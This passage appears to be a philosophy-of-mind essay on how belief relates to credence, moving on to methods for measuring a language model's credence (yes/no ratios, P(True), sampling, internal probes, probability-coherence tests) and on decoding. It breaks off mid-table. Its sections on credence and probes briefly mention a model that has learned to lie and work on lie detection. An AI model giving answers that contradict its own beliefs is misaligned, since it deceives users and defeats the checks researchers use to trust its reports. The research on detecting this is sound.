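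Levi's theory lets the thinker choose only the strongest proposition she accepts, and her other beliefs follow from it. "Ticket 1 will lose" then amounts to "one of the other nine will win", and believing that all ten will lose means accepting a contradiction, which is certain to be an error. Under Levi's rule, she rules out a ticket winning only if its chance of winning is below her cutoff. With ten tickets, the cutoff is at most 0.1 and each ticket's chance is exactly 0.1, so she suspends judgement however bold she is.

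This makes her beliefs consistent again, but they now depend on which question she asks. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two answers and the cutoff is half her boldness, so she believes the ticket will lose if her boldness is above 0.2. Someone who has written a long book faces a harder problem, because she cannot believe each of its claims without believing that they are all true.

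It seems tolerable that what a thinker believes depends on the question, since the best-guess view has the same consequence. But a risk-averse thinker who chooses her beliefs one at a time has no good answer to the objection. She would turn down ten gambles that together guarantee her a gain, and the theory doesn't explain why she should treat them separately.

### Risk in the rule or in the utilities

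Pettigrew defends expected utility theory against Buchak's theory by building risk aversion into the utilities. For someone who dislikes gambling, winning a dollar by luck is not as good as receiving a dollar for certain. Once her utilities include such differences, expected utility theory can reproduce the preferences that Buchak's rule was meant to allow.

The single ticket shows what this would involve for belief. The risk-averse thinker values the belief that it will lose at −0.14. An expected utility calculation gives the same result if the belief is worth only 0.4 to her when true, because 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.14. For ρ(p) = p², a true belief formed at credence p must be worth p(R + W) − W, which increases with her confidence. This isn't absurd, because many philosophers think a lucky true belief is worth less than a well-supported one, but it means that R no longer measures only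 the value of being right.

A simpler translation keeps the two values fixed and makes W larger. A risk-neutral thinker with a W of about 10.5 has the same threshold for a single proposition, about 0.91. The two thinkers differ when they consider all ten tickets together. The risk-neutral thinker expects 9 − 10.5 = −1.5 from believing of each ticket that it will lose, so she suspends judgement. The risk-averse thinker, whose W is 5, believes all ten propositions.

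So sets of beliefs can distinguish caution about risk from a strong dislike of error, which a single threshold cannot do. But the risk-neutral thinker's response seems to be the cautious one here, which counts against the risk function. A guarantee of nine truths and one error is a strange reason to believe ten propositions when none was worth believing alone. Pettigrew's treatment therefore looks better for belief, whatever we conclude about bets on money, unless the thinker chooses a single strongest proposition, as Levi requires.

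### Statistical evidence

Buchak's own main doubt concerns the kind of evidence a person has. In *Belief: What is it Good for?*, MacFarlane (2023) reports Buchak's 2014 argument. You leave a conference room and return to find your phone missing. One of the three people in the room, a man and two women, must have taken it, and you know nothing else about them. Statistics show that men commit 98 per cent of phone thefts. You may have a very high credence that the man took your phone, but Buchak thinks it would be wrong to resent him. If you had instead seen a suspicious bulge in his jacket and noticed that he would not meet your eye, you might believe he was the thief and reasonably resent him, even if your credence were lower than the statistics would have made it.

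According to Buchak, resentment and blame require belief, and their strength depends on how bad the act was. Someone who believes that you stole a candy bar, and has a credence of 0.99 that you did, feels slightly indignant. If she has a credence of only 0.2 that you stole from a hungry orphan, and doesn't believe that you did, she should feel no indignation, even though the expected amount of blame you deserve may be higher than in the candy bar case.

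The phone case is a problem for every account that derives belief from credences and values alone. If a credence of 0.98 is too low for belief, then so is the lower credence based on the bulge, as long as R, W and ρ stay the same. A defender could say that W is larger when the evidence is statistical. This gives the right verdict, but the false belief would be the same in both cases, and it is hard to see why it would be a worse error in one of them.

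A better reply is that you do believe the man took your phone, but resentment requires something more, such as knowledge. MacFarlane holds that you can't resent a man for stealing your phone unless you believe he stole it, because of what resentment is. This makes belief necessary for resentment without making it sufficient, so the fact that resentment would be wrong doesn't show that you lack the belief.

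Still, most people would hesitate to say outright "He took it" on the strength of crime statistics, just as they hesitate to say that a lottery ticket will lose. Buchak leans towards the view that no formal rule connects belief with credence, though she isn't certain that cases like these rule one out. Even if they do, she expects belief and credence to go together in most cases, because both respond to the same evidence. The choice account could then be roughly right about ordinary evidence, but high credence and little harm from error would not be enough for belief in every case.

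### Choice and practical stakes

People cannot usually believe things at will. If someone offered you a large prize for believing that Hammershøi died in 1915, you could say that he did, but you could not believe it just to win the prize. This seems to show that believing is not much like accepting a bet.

One reply is that the theory gives a standard for judging beliefs and does not describe how people form them. A driver may brake without deliberating, and we can still ask whether braking was the best thing to do given what she knew. On this reading the theory does not require beliefs to be voluntary, but it also does not explain why people believe what they do. The objection does not affect a similar theory of when to assert, because people can normally choose whether to say something.

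The prize also seems to be the wrong kind of reason for a belief, because it has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Practical consequences raise the same problem. In MacFarlane's example, Sam can walk along a narrow board over a shallow ditch to reach his lunch. Getting there is worth 1 to him, and staying put or falling into the ditch is worth −1. With a credence of 0.99 that he will not fall, crossing has an expected utility of 0.98. If the same board is over a chasm 100 metres deep, where a fall is worth −1,000, the expected utility of crossing is −9.01, so Sam should go without lunch. With a credence of 0.999, he should cross the chasm too. Yet he is no more likely to fall into the chasm than into the ditch, and MacFarlane thinks Sam still believes that he would get across.

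If W included the harm from falling, Sam would have to give up this belief when he saw the chasm. Some philosophers accept such conclusions and defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes affect what a person believes, or what she is justified in believing or knows. In an example from Buchak, you think the sandwich in the fridge is almond butter rather than peanut butter. Your credence might be high enough for belief if your guest slightly dislikes peanuts, but not if she is allergic to them. Weatherson has proposed, roughly, that a person believes something when treating it as certain would not change her preferences about anything that matters to her. By this test, Sam believes he will get across the ditch, but not that he will get across the chasm.

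Buchak objects that if belief aims at truth, it is unclear why practical stakes should affect the standard for belief. MacFarlane objects that if credences and utilities determine what a person believes, her beliefs add nothing to the explanation of what she does. His objection also applies to the risk-weighted account, and a defender of that account probably has to accept it.

But she need not accept pragmatic encroachment, because she can restrict R and W to epistemic gains and losses. Sam then keeps the belief at the edge of the chasm, and only the value of crossing changes. MacFarlane gives another example of belief without willingness to bet, based on work by David Owens. A woman is ashamed that her ancestors were slaveholders, so she must believe that they were. She may still reasonably refuse a bet that pays her a dollar if they were and costs her a hundred if they were not, since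 accepting it would require a credence above 0.99.

But if W is purely epistemic, changing the practical stakes alone cannot change it. Suppose a quiz contestant starts saying "I don't know" when the penalty for wrong answers rises. She has changed what she is willing to say, but she may still believe what she believed before.

Other philosophers accept that stakes influence how people use their beliefs but do not equate belief with the result of a calculation about stakes. MacFarlane describes Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder's view that a belief is a default disposition to treat a proposition as true in reasoning. Someone deciding between a train and a taxi assumes that the train will take 30 minutes and cost two euros. She ignores the chance of a strike or a lost ticket because nobody could work through every possibility. If the stakes rise, she can stop relying on the assumption. MacFarlane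 doubts that relying on it saves much effort, since she has to keep track of the probabilities and stakes to know when to stop. He compares her to a parent who lets a teenager drive but has to watch the road as carefully as if the parent were driving.

In *Outright Belief*, Wedgwood proposes that each person has two sets of credences. Theoretical credences register how much justification the person has, and practical credences guide the person's decisions. Someone believes a proposition outright when they are stably disposed to give it a practical credence of 1 for all normal purposes. You can therefore believe that Dublin is the capital of Ireland and still refuse a bet that pays a dollar if it is and has you tortured to death if it is not. For such an abnormal decision, you switch to practical credences that give the proposition less than 1. Your theoretical credence, which was below 1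 all along, helps to guide the switch. Wedgwood could say the same about Sam and the chasm.

Something like Levi's choice then reappears in how practical credences arise. A practical credence has a penalty that increases with its distance from the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The rational practical credence is the one with the lowest expected penalty, calculated from the person's theoretical credences. The stakes determine the shape of the penalty. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the practical credence equals the theoretical credence. If it is the cube, a theoretical credence of 0.9 gives a practical credence of 0.75. If it is the distance to the power of 1.1, the same theoretical credence gives a practical credence less than a billionth short of 1.

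That is not a practical credence of 1. If the penalty is the distance raised to a power above 1, the practical credence is 1 only when the theoretical credence is already 1. Other penalties allow it sooner. If the penalty is the distance plus its square, for example, the best practical credence is exactly 1 whenever the theoretical credence is at least 0.75. In general, for a smooth penalty of the kind Wedgwood requires, let R be its slope at distance 0 and W its slope at distance 1. The practical credence is then 1 when the theoretical credence reaches W / (R + W), which is the risk-neutral threshold again. So his theory allows a choice between truth and error, but the choice concerns a lasting policy for normal situations, and a single alarming bet does not end the belief.

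MacFarlane thinks that choosing well depends on credences and has little to do with belief. In his view, beliefs keep track of what a person would accept as a reason when she explains or defends a decision to others. People can coordinate on a short list of agreed facts much more easily than on all their degrees of confidence. He concludes that we cannot sensibly ascribe beliefs to a solitary AI, because it does not give or ask for reasons.

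### What commitment adds

In ordinary speech, a committed person stays with something when it becomes difficult, which takes more than passing a threshold. Buchak's account of faith describes this kind of commitment. *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority* defines faith in a claim as a willingness to take risks on it without regard for further evidence, and to follow through even if some evidence turns up against it. If you have faith that a friend will keep your secrets, you confide in her without first asking around, and you continue to confide in her after someone calls her a gossip.

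This can maximise expected utility under three conditions. The person's credence must already be high, evidence against the claim must be fairly inconclusive, and committing must have benefits that she would lose by backing out. In the case of the secret, suppose that telling your friend is worth 1 if she keeps it and −4 if she does not, that not telling her is worth 0, and that your credence that she will keep it is 0.9. Telling her without asking anyone is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. You could first ask an acquaintance, who would warn you about a trustworthy friend 10 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 60 per cent of the time. A warning would lower your credence to 0.6, and you would keep the secret to yourself. Asking first is worth 0.81 − 0.16 = 0.65, so you should ask.

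Suppose that confiding in a trustworthy friend without checking up on her is worth an extra 0.2. Committing yourself is then worth 0.68, and you should not ask. But if you hear the warning anyway, confiding in her is worth 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.88, and only your earlier commitment favours it. Buchak accepts that a person's reasons over time can conflict in this way with her reasons at a particular moment. She also thinks that definitive evidence against a claim can make it rational to give up faith in it.

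Believing a claim means taking a risk on it, so a belief can also be an act of faith. Buchak thinks it may be beneficial to believe unwaveringly that a friend is trustworthy, or to have a settled commitment to the core claims of a scientific tradition, because so much other reasoning depends on them. But most beliefs are not like this. Levi held that a person may accept an answer and keep looking for evidence about it. Someone could decide that Hammershøi died in 1916 and look up the date a minute later. The formula for the value of committing is used to decide whether to believe the claim now. It doesn't determine whether to stop checking or resist a correction.

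The philosopher Keshav Singh uses "commitment" in another sense. On his account, to believe something is to represent it as true by committing yourself to its truth, which you do by making your representation answerable to the standard of truth. Similarly, someone who makes a promise gives other people a standard by which to judge what she does next. This commitment separates belief from supposing or imagining. The painter Hammershøi died in 1916, so you would be mistaken if you believed that he died in 1915, but not if you only imagined it.

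Credences do not seem to be right or wrong in the way beliefs are. MacFarlane points out that if you have a credence of 0.94 that four coins did not all land heads, but they did, your credence was not incorrect, whereas a belief that they did not all land heads would have been. The choice account reflects this difference by penalizing false beliefs, but it does not explain it. The same penalty of −W could apply to a wrong guess in a game, even though the player never committed herself to the guess being true. The account therefore needs something like Singh's idea to be an account of belief in particular. It does not need Buchak's idea of faith, which is a further commitment that a believer may or may not make.

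### Weak and strong belief

The remaining dispute is about how much confidence ordinary belief requires. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that it requires very little. Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, sets out their evidence, mainly from what sounds acceptable in English. "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine, while "It's raining but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds odd. So a person seems to need less evidence to believe something than to assert it. If three horses have chances of 45, 28 and 27 per cent, it also seems fine to say "I believe horse A will win" of the favourite, although it will probably lose.

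Their other evidence comes from negation. "I don't think she's coming" usually means "I think she's not coming". "Want" behaves the same way, but stronger verbs such as "need" do not, which suggests that "think" and "believe" also describe weak attitudes.

Clarke replies that "I believe it's raining" may be a cautious way of saying that it is raining, rather than a report of a state of mind. The evidence from negation also varies between languages in ways that seem to have little to do with the attitudes. English "hope" follows the pattern of "think", but German "hoffen" does not. In a horse race, everyone assumes that nobody has conclusive evidence, so people expect only a guess.

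His main argument is that English has other ways to attribute belief. He compared translations of the Bible, where dozens of translators had tried to express the same thought, and settled on "has concluded that", "is satisfied that", "holds that" and "maintains that". These expressions behave differently under negation. If Tim isn't satisfied that it is legal to turn right, it doesn't follow that he is satisfied that it is illegal. We can also say that Tim thinks it is legal but isn't satisfied that it is, or that he has concluded he can turn right but isn't certain. So English speakers seem to recognise an attitude stronger than thinking something likely and weaker than certainty.

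One objection is that "holds" and "maintains" describe what people say rather than what they believe. Clarke answers that the two should be hard to separate if belief and assertion have the same standard, but whether they do is part of the dispute. "Has concluded" and "is satisfied" are better evidence for his claim that there is a strong ordinary notion of belief, but they don't show that "believe" usually refers to it.

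The choice account can represent part of this difference by varying W. A thinker whose credence that horse A will win is 0.45 can believe that it will win if W is low enough, but not if W is high. But weak belief also depends on how likely the alternatives are. If horse A's chance stays at 45 per cent and a single rival has the other 55, hardly anyone would say she thinks horse A will win. A fixed value of W cannot account for this, so a defender has to let W change with the alternatives or treat weak belief as a best guess. Strong belief fits a fixed threshold better. If a person has a credence of 0.45 that Hammershøi died in 1916 and considers no other year likelier, she may well think that he died that year, but it would be false to say she has concluded it.

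## What counts as a language model's credence

All these accounts of belief start from a credence but disagree about what else belief requires. To apply any of them to a chatbot, we first need to know what counts as its credence. The 0.45 that the chatbot gives to "1916" could be its credence, but we can't assume that it is.

### Words and propositions

The probability that some words come next can differ greatly from the probability that they are true. After the words "Many people wrongly think Hammershøi died in", a good predictor of text would give 1915 a high probability because that year is wrong.

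A model can also word the same answer in many ways. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.20 to the reply "He died in 1916", 0.15 to "Hammershøi died in 1916" and 0.05 to "1916". Together, these replies have a probability of 0.40. It might also give 0.10 to "I can't help with that", which lowers the probability that it names any given year without making that year less likely to be the right one.

### The yes/no ratio

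Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, get from words to propositions by asking the model a yes-or-no question. They call this link the Minimal Assent Connection. The question is "Is it the case that p?", where p is the proposition. Let as(p) be the total probability of all the replies that agree, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and let ds(p) be the total for all the replies that disagree. The model's credence in p is then

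cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model is asked whether Hammershøi died in 1916. It assigns probability 0.36 to "yes", 0.06 to other ways of agreeing, 0.21 to "no" and 0.07 to other ways of disagreeing. The remaining 0.30 goes to replies such as "I'm not sure" and "I can't answer that". The total for agreeing, as(p), is 0.42 and the total for disagreeing, ds(p), is 0.28, so the credence is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. A shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no" gives 0.36 / 0.57, or about 0.63. Hofweber and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine how closely the shortcut matches the full calculation for a given model.

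The same model might still give 1916 a probability of 0.45 when someone asks for the year. The answers to the two questions use different words, and nothing in a language model's design forces the two numbers to agree.

The formula leaves out the 0.30 probability of other replies, some of which seem relevant. Keeling and Street, who consider the same formula, object that "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" express attitudes to the proposition just as "yes" and "no" do. They see no obvious way to combine, say, a probability of 0.70 for "yes" and 0.12 for "probably" into one credence.

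Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies on purpose, because they want to check whether a model's hedges match its credence. The check would be circular if the hedges helped determine the credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", so that only the first half counts as agreement. This works for "I am quite sure", but "probably" doesn't contain an unqualified "yes" to separate out. In an extreme case, a model might reply "I'm not sure" with a probability of 0.99, "yes" with 0.009 and "no" with 0.001. The formula gives the model a credence of 0.9, which seems wrong.

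Using the ratio also assumes that the model's replies are sincere. Hofweber and colleagues accept that the ratio would fail for a model that had learned to lie, because its answers would contradict its beliefs.

### Answer options and P(True)

In a common form of token-probability confidence, a researcher reads the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question and rescales the numbers to sum to 1. This avoids the problem of paraphrases, because the model only has to produce a letter. But the result depends on which options the researcher lists. If the only options are 1916 and 1915, the chatbot's 0.45 and 0.30 become 0.60 and 0.40, provided that listing the options changes nothing else. If the only options are 1915 and 1918, then 1915 rises from 0.30 to about 0.67, although it is wrong. At best, the rescaled number is a credence on the assumption that one of the listed answers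 is right.

P(True) can be measured without a list of possible answers. The researcher asks the model a question, then shows it its answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". Keeling and Street cite 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues for measures of this kind. P(True) doesn't split an answer's probability between different wordings, because the follow-up question is whether the answer is true as the model worded it.

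This check assumes that the model evaluates the answer afresh. Post-training might instead have made the model likely to defend whatever it has already written, or to back down when a user asks if it is sure. Separate checks may also be inconsistent. If P(True) is 0.7 for "1916" in one conversation and 0.5 for "1915" in another, the two add up to more than 1, although at most one of the answers is right.

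Keeling and Street raise another problem for all measures that rely on output probabilities. Models give different probabilities to "yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the questions mean the same thing. A researcher who treats one of these probabilities as the model's credence has to explain why that question's wording is the right one.

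### Repeated samples and stated confidence

Another method needs only the model's replies. The researcher asks the same question many times in separate conversations and counts how often each answer comes up. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, its credence is supposedly about 0.95. If it names him in 40 trials, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, its credence in Fincher is about 0.40.

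When an answer is a single token, these frequencies approach the model's output probabilities as the number of trials grows, so they are not independent evidence about its credence. They also depend on the software's settings. One of these, temperature, makes the probabilities more or less extreme before the software draws a token, without changing the network itself. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot answers 1916 about 45 times in a hundred. If we treat each year as one token and all the remaining years as one option, this becomes about 62 times at a temperature of 0.5 and about 35 times at a temperature of 2.

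Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full range of tokens at the temperature used in training, which is usually 1. This removes the distortion, but they still know of no mechanism that would make a model's credences show up reliably in the frequencies.

A researcher can also ask a model how confident it is, but the software draws the reply at random, as it does all its text. A model that answers "75%" might have answered "90%" on another pass. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't be a direct reading of a credence. Many reports clustered around 95% would be better evidence, because a person with a credence of 0.95 might also report slightly different numbers on different days.

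A model might report a stable credence without arriving at it by introspection. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that a model answers questions about its beliefs by examining its internal state, since it only has to give a reasonable answer of the kind its training favoured. A number produced this way could still help predict what the model does next.

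### What researchers mean by a model's credence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean "credence" literally. If it were just a convenient name for these numbers, none of this would matter much. Researchers support their claims about a model's confidence with measurements, as if there were a fact to discover, and they make these claims about propositions on films and history as well as about which token comes next. Many also hope to build honest models, not just models that give users useful numbers, and honesty requires a difference between reporting one's confidence and imitating someone who reports it well.

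A credence in this literal sense is a mental state that helps explain what its owner does. Economists often use a less demanding notion, in which a person's credences are whatever numbers best represent her choices. Keeling and Street set that notion aside because researchers who measure a model's confidence hope to learn about its processing. The literal reading requires that a computer can have the same kind of state as a brain, which it could if credences are defined by the role they play.

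Keeling and Street's second claim is that such states plausibly exist in language models. The best argument for this is that credences might explain what models can do. A model can move through a simulated space using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Researchers can also use a network's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. This suggests that the network holds information about truth, but not that this information takes the form of degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street point out that researchers could make the same predictions if models had desires whose strength varied with the truth of the sentences.

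Third, they claim that even if models have credences, the usual measures may fail to track them because of the problems with wording, temperature and random reports.

Hofweber and colleagues have a different doubt, which applies only to some models. Like Singh, they hold that truth is the standard for belief but not for imagining. The internal states of a network trained only to predict text serve their purpose if they help it predict the text, whether or not they are true. On this view, such a network has no beliefs even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful replies, which makes truth part of the internal states' purpose. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters may reward what they think is true rather than what is true.

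Levinstein and Herrmann reject a simpler argument, that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. They reply that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so is useful. A model might likewise track the truth because it helps with predicting text. The comparison shows that the training goal doesn't rule out states that work like beliefs. It doesn't answer Hofweber and colleagues, who could agree that such states exist and still deny that they are defective when false. But how a state works seems more important than its purpose for explaining what a model does.

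### Probes

If replies are unreliable evidence, researchers can instead examine the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute). A probe is a small separate program that uses some of these activations to predict whether the sentence the network is processing is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on thousands of sentences labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They then tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, with good results.

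In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30b model. Probes trained on other topics classified 81 to 83 per cent of sentences about scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set, but accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned a property that coincided with truth in the training sentences, such as being true and containing no negation.

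Burns and colleagues designed a probe that can be trained without labels. It assigns one number to a sentence and another to its negation, and training rewards pairs that sum to about 1. Training also penalizes the square of the smaller number, to stop the probe from always outputting 0.5. The penalty is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the numbers towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, these probes learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

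Even an accurate probe might not reveal a credence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe could likewise extract accurate probabilities from activations that the network uses in some other way, or does not use at all.

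### Four standards for a belief representation

These failures led the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, to ask what would make an internal state count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things the model should know. It matters because beliefs are supposed to help explain a model's success, and mostly false ones wouldn't. But researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

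Coherence means that the state behaves roughly as logic and probability require. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should also be equally confident that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and that "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence alone is too weak to show that the state is a credence, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies a related idea to factual answers by checking whether a model also gets neighbouring facts right. In the Hammershøi case, we might ask the model whether he lived to see the end of the First World War.

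Uniformity means that one decoding method works across different topics. Without it, researchers could not use a probe to find out what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves.

Use means that an internal state helps determine the model's output in the way a belief would. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers could alter the activations that supposedly represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that they represent it as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the original activations as a belief. The test is hard to apply in general because the effect of a belief on behavior also depends on goals, and true beliefs would help a model deceive people as much as inform them.

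Later work on probes gave mixed evidence about uniformity. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction in activation space along which true sentences lie further than false ones. The direction seemed to differ even between closely related sentences, such as positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes work better at later layers when sentences are logically more complex. A network might evaluate "A" and "B" before "A and B", and a decoding method that allowed for this could still be uniform.

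The four standards apply to a model at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable its beliefs must be over time. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies this with a guessing game in which a model must secretly choose something and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model's internal state could shift from a horse to a zebra halfway through while all its answers remained consistent, so someone who read only the answers would not notice the change.

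### Do the numbers obey probability theory?

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. A person who gives a probability of 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that pays back exactly $1. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and a person is vulnerable to one whenever her probabilities violate the basic axioms of probability.

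Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of future events. They tested whether the forecasts followed three rules. The probabilities of all the outcomes must sum to 1, equivalent descriptions of an event must get the same probability, and an event must not get a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95 per cent with critics than to score at least 90. When the researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked about related events in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

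The improvement might come from arithmetic rather than stable credences. Once a model has written that one team has a 60 per cent chance, it can subtract to get a fitting number for the others. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models understand the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. If so, a number from one conversation may not tell us the model's credence in another.

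Probability theory also governs how credences should change. Suppose a thinker has a credence of 0.45 that Hammershøi died in 1916 and is about to check a catalogue. She thinks the probability that it will give 1916 is 0.9 if that is the right year and 0.1 if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, her credence should rise to about 0.88 if the catalogue gives 1916 and fall to about 0.08 if it does not. Weighted by how likely she thinks these results are (0.46 and 0.54), the two new credences average 0.45, her current credence. If the average were higher or lower, she would already expect her credence to rise or fall.

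*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses this averaging rule to test models' reported beliefs. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which models violated a closely related rule on simple artificial data. Other results are more favourable. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models shown a series of coin flips broadly followed Bayes' theorem, and that their errors came mostly from poor starting assumptions. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely.

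Filbry and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before answering strongly affects how consistent a model's probabilities are. They had models play Twenty Questions about animals, and calculated the correct probabilities from each model's own judgements about how well the answers fitted each animal. Without reasoning, all five models soon departed from these probabilities. With reasoning, the best of them stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Models also had to identify invented proteins from experimental results. Reasoning models got almost exactly the right probabilities in the simpler version of this test, but the prompt had supplied all the numbers they needed. The animal game is better evidence of credences, because a model can calculate from supplied numbers without having credences about the proteins, just as a student can solve a textbook problem about coloured balls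 without having any credences about balls.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also judged models by their own numbers. They compared several ways for a model to update on new evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

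The catalogue example shows how this could happen. If the catalogue gives 1916 with probability 0.6 when that date is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, the credence should rise from 0.45 to only about 0.55. A model that overrates the catalogue and calculates correctly ends up at 0.88, while one that ignores its own estimate of the catalogue's reliability and moves to 0.60 ends up closer to 0.55. But the second model's credence is then unclear, because its earlier numbers imply 0.88 and its latest report is 0.60.

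Incoherent numbers do not prove that a model has no credences. People are often incoherent too, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that someone can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. Hofweber and colleagues think incoherence counts against a model's rationality but not against its having credences. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that if a model's confidence changes greatly whenever we rephrase a sentence, we no longer know what it would mean to say that it believes one thing rather than another.

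### When an answer diverges from a credence

Suppose a model's token probability for 1916 is 0.45, its yes/no ratio is 0.60 and its P(True) is 0.70. If an unhedged answer requires a credence above 0.5, the token probability is too low to justify "Hammershøi died in 1916", but the other two measures are high enough. Anyone who says that the answer diverges from the model's credence therefore has to name a measure and give a reason to think it tracks credence. The measure should give about the same number when we rephrase the question, and its numbers for rival answers should not add up to more than 1. We should also take the measurements in the same context as the answer, since a model's numbers can change from one conversation to the next.

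The credence must also help produce the answer. If researchers could change the internal state from 0.45 to 0.95 without affecting anything the model wrote, a mismatch between the state and the reply would not be significant.

We also need to know which answers a given credence would justify. Even a credence of 0.45 can be enough for commitment when being wrong matters little, so we can't count an unhedged answer given with low credence as a divergence until we have fixed R, W and the attitude to risk. The clearest divergence would be a model that answers "1915" while its credence in 1916 is higher, because no risk function ranks the less probable of two answers first when both have the same R and W.

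Researchers who can't establish all this can still report a definite result if they name the two measurements they compared. For instance, they might find that a model stated 90 per cent confidence in an answer to which it had given a token probability of 0.45. These measurements don't match, even if neither is a credence.

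## How a probability distribution becomes one flat answer

In the Hammershøi case, the model gives 0.45 to 1916, 0.30 to 1915, 0.15 to 1918 and 0.10 to all other years combined. The software turns these numbers into a sentence using a decoding procedure, a rule for choosing each token. Different rules can produce different answers from the same probabilities.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. If we treat each year as one token, a hundred runs all give 1916. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produces each year roughly in proportion to its probability. In a hundred runs, 1916 would usually come up between 35 and 55 times.

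Greedy decoding is closer than sampling to choosing a favoured proposition. When all the years have the same R and W, the most probable year is the best one to commit to under any risk function, and greedy decoding picks it. Sampling reproduces the distribution without singling out any year. A thinker with a credence of 0.45 in 1916 would have no reason to answer 1915 in 30 conversations out of a hundred. If her credences are calibrated, she would be right 45 per cent of the time by always saying 1916, but only about 32 per cent of the time by sampling. When sampling, she would say 1916 with probability 0.45 and be right 45 per cent of those times, say 1915 with probability 0.30 and be right 30 per cent of those times, and so on.

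Greedy decoding and sampling both treat "I don't know" as just another string of tokens, with no separate decision about whether to abstain. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.35 and the years share the remaining 0.65 in the same proportions as before. 1916 then has about 0.29, so greedy decoding outputs "I don't know". If "I don't know" has only 0.25, 1916 has about 0.34 and greedy decoding outputs 1916, even though the relative probabilities of the years haven't changed. Greedy decoding compares the probabilities of two replies, whereas the commitment rule compares the probability of being right with a threshold set by R and W. Under either decoding procedure, the penalty for an error can affect the answer only by changing the network's probabilities.

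### Several wordings of one answer

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer because it selects the opening words before it reaches the year. Suppose the model can begin its answer in three ways, and the year it gives depends partly on the opening. The table shows the probability of each complete sentence.

| Opening | 1916 | 1915 | 1918 | Other years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He died in" | 0.10 | **0.25** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
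| "Hammershøi died in" | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| "The painter died in" | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

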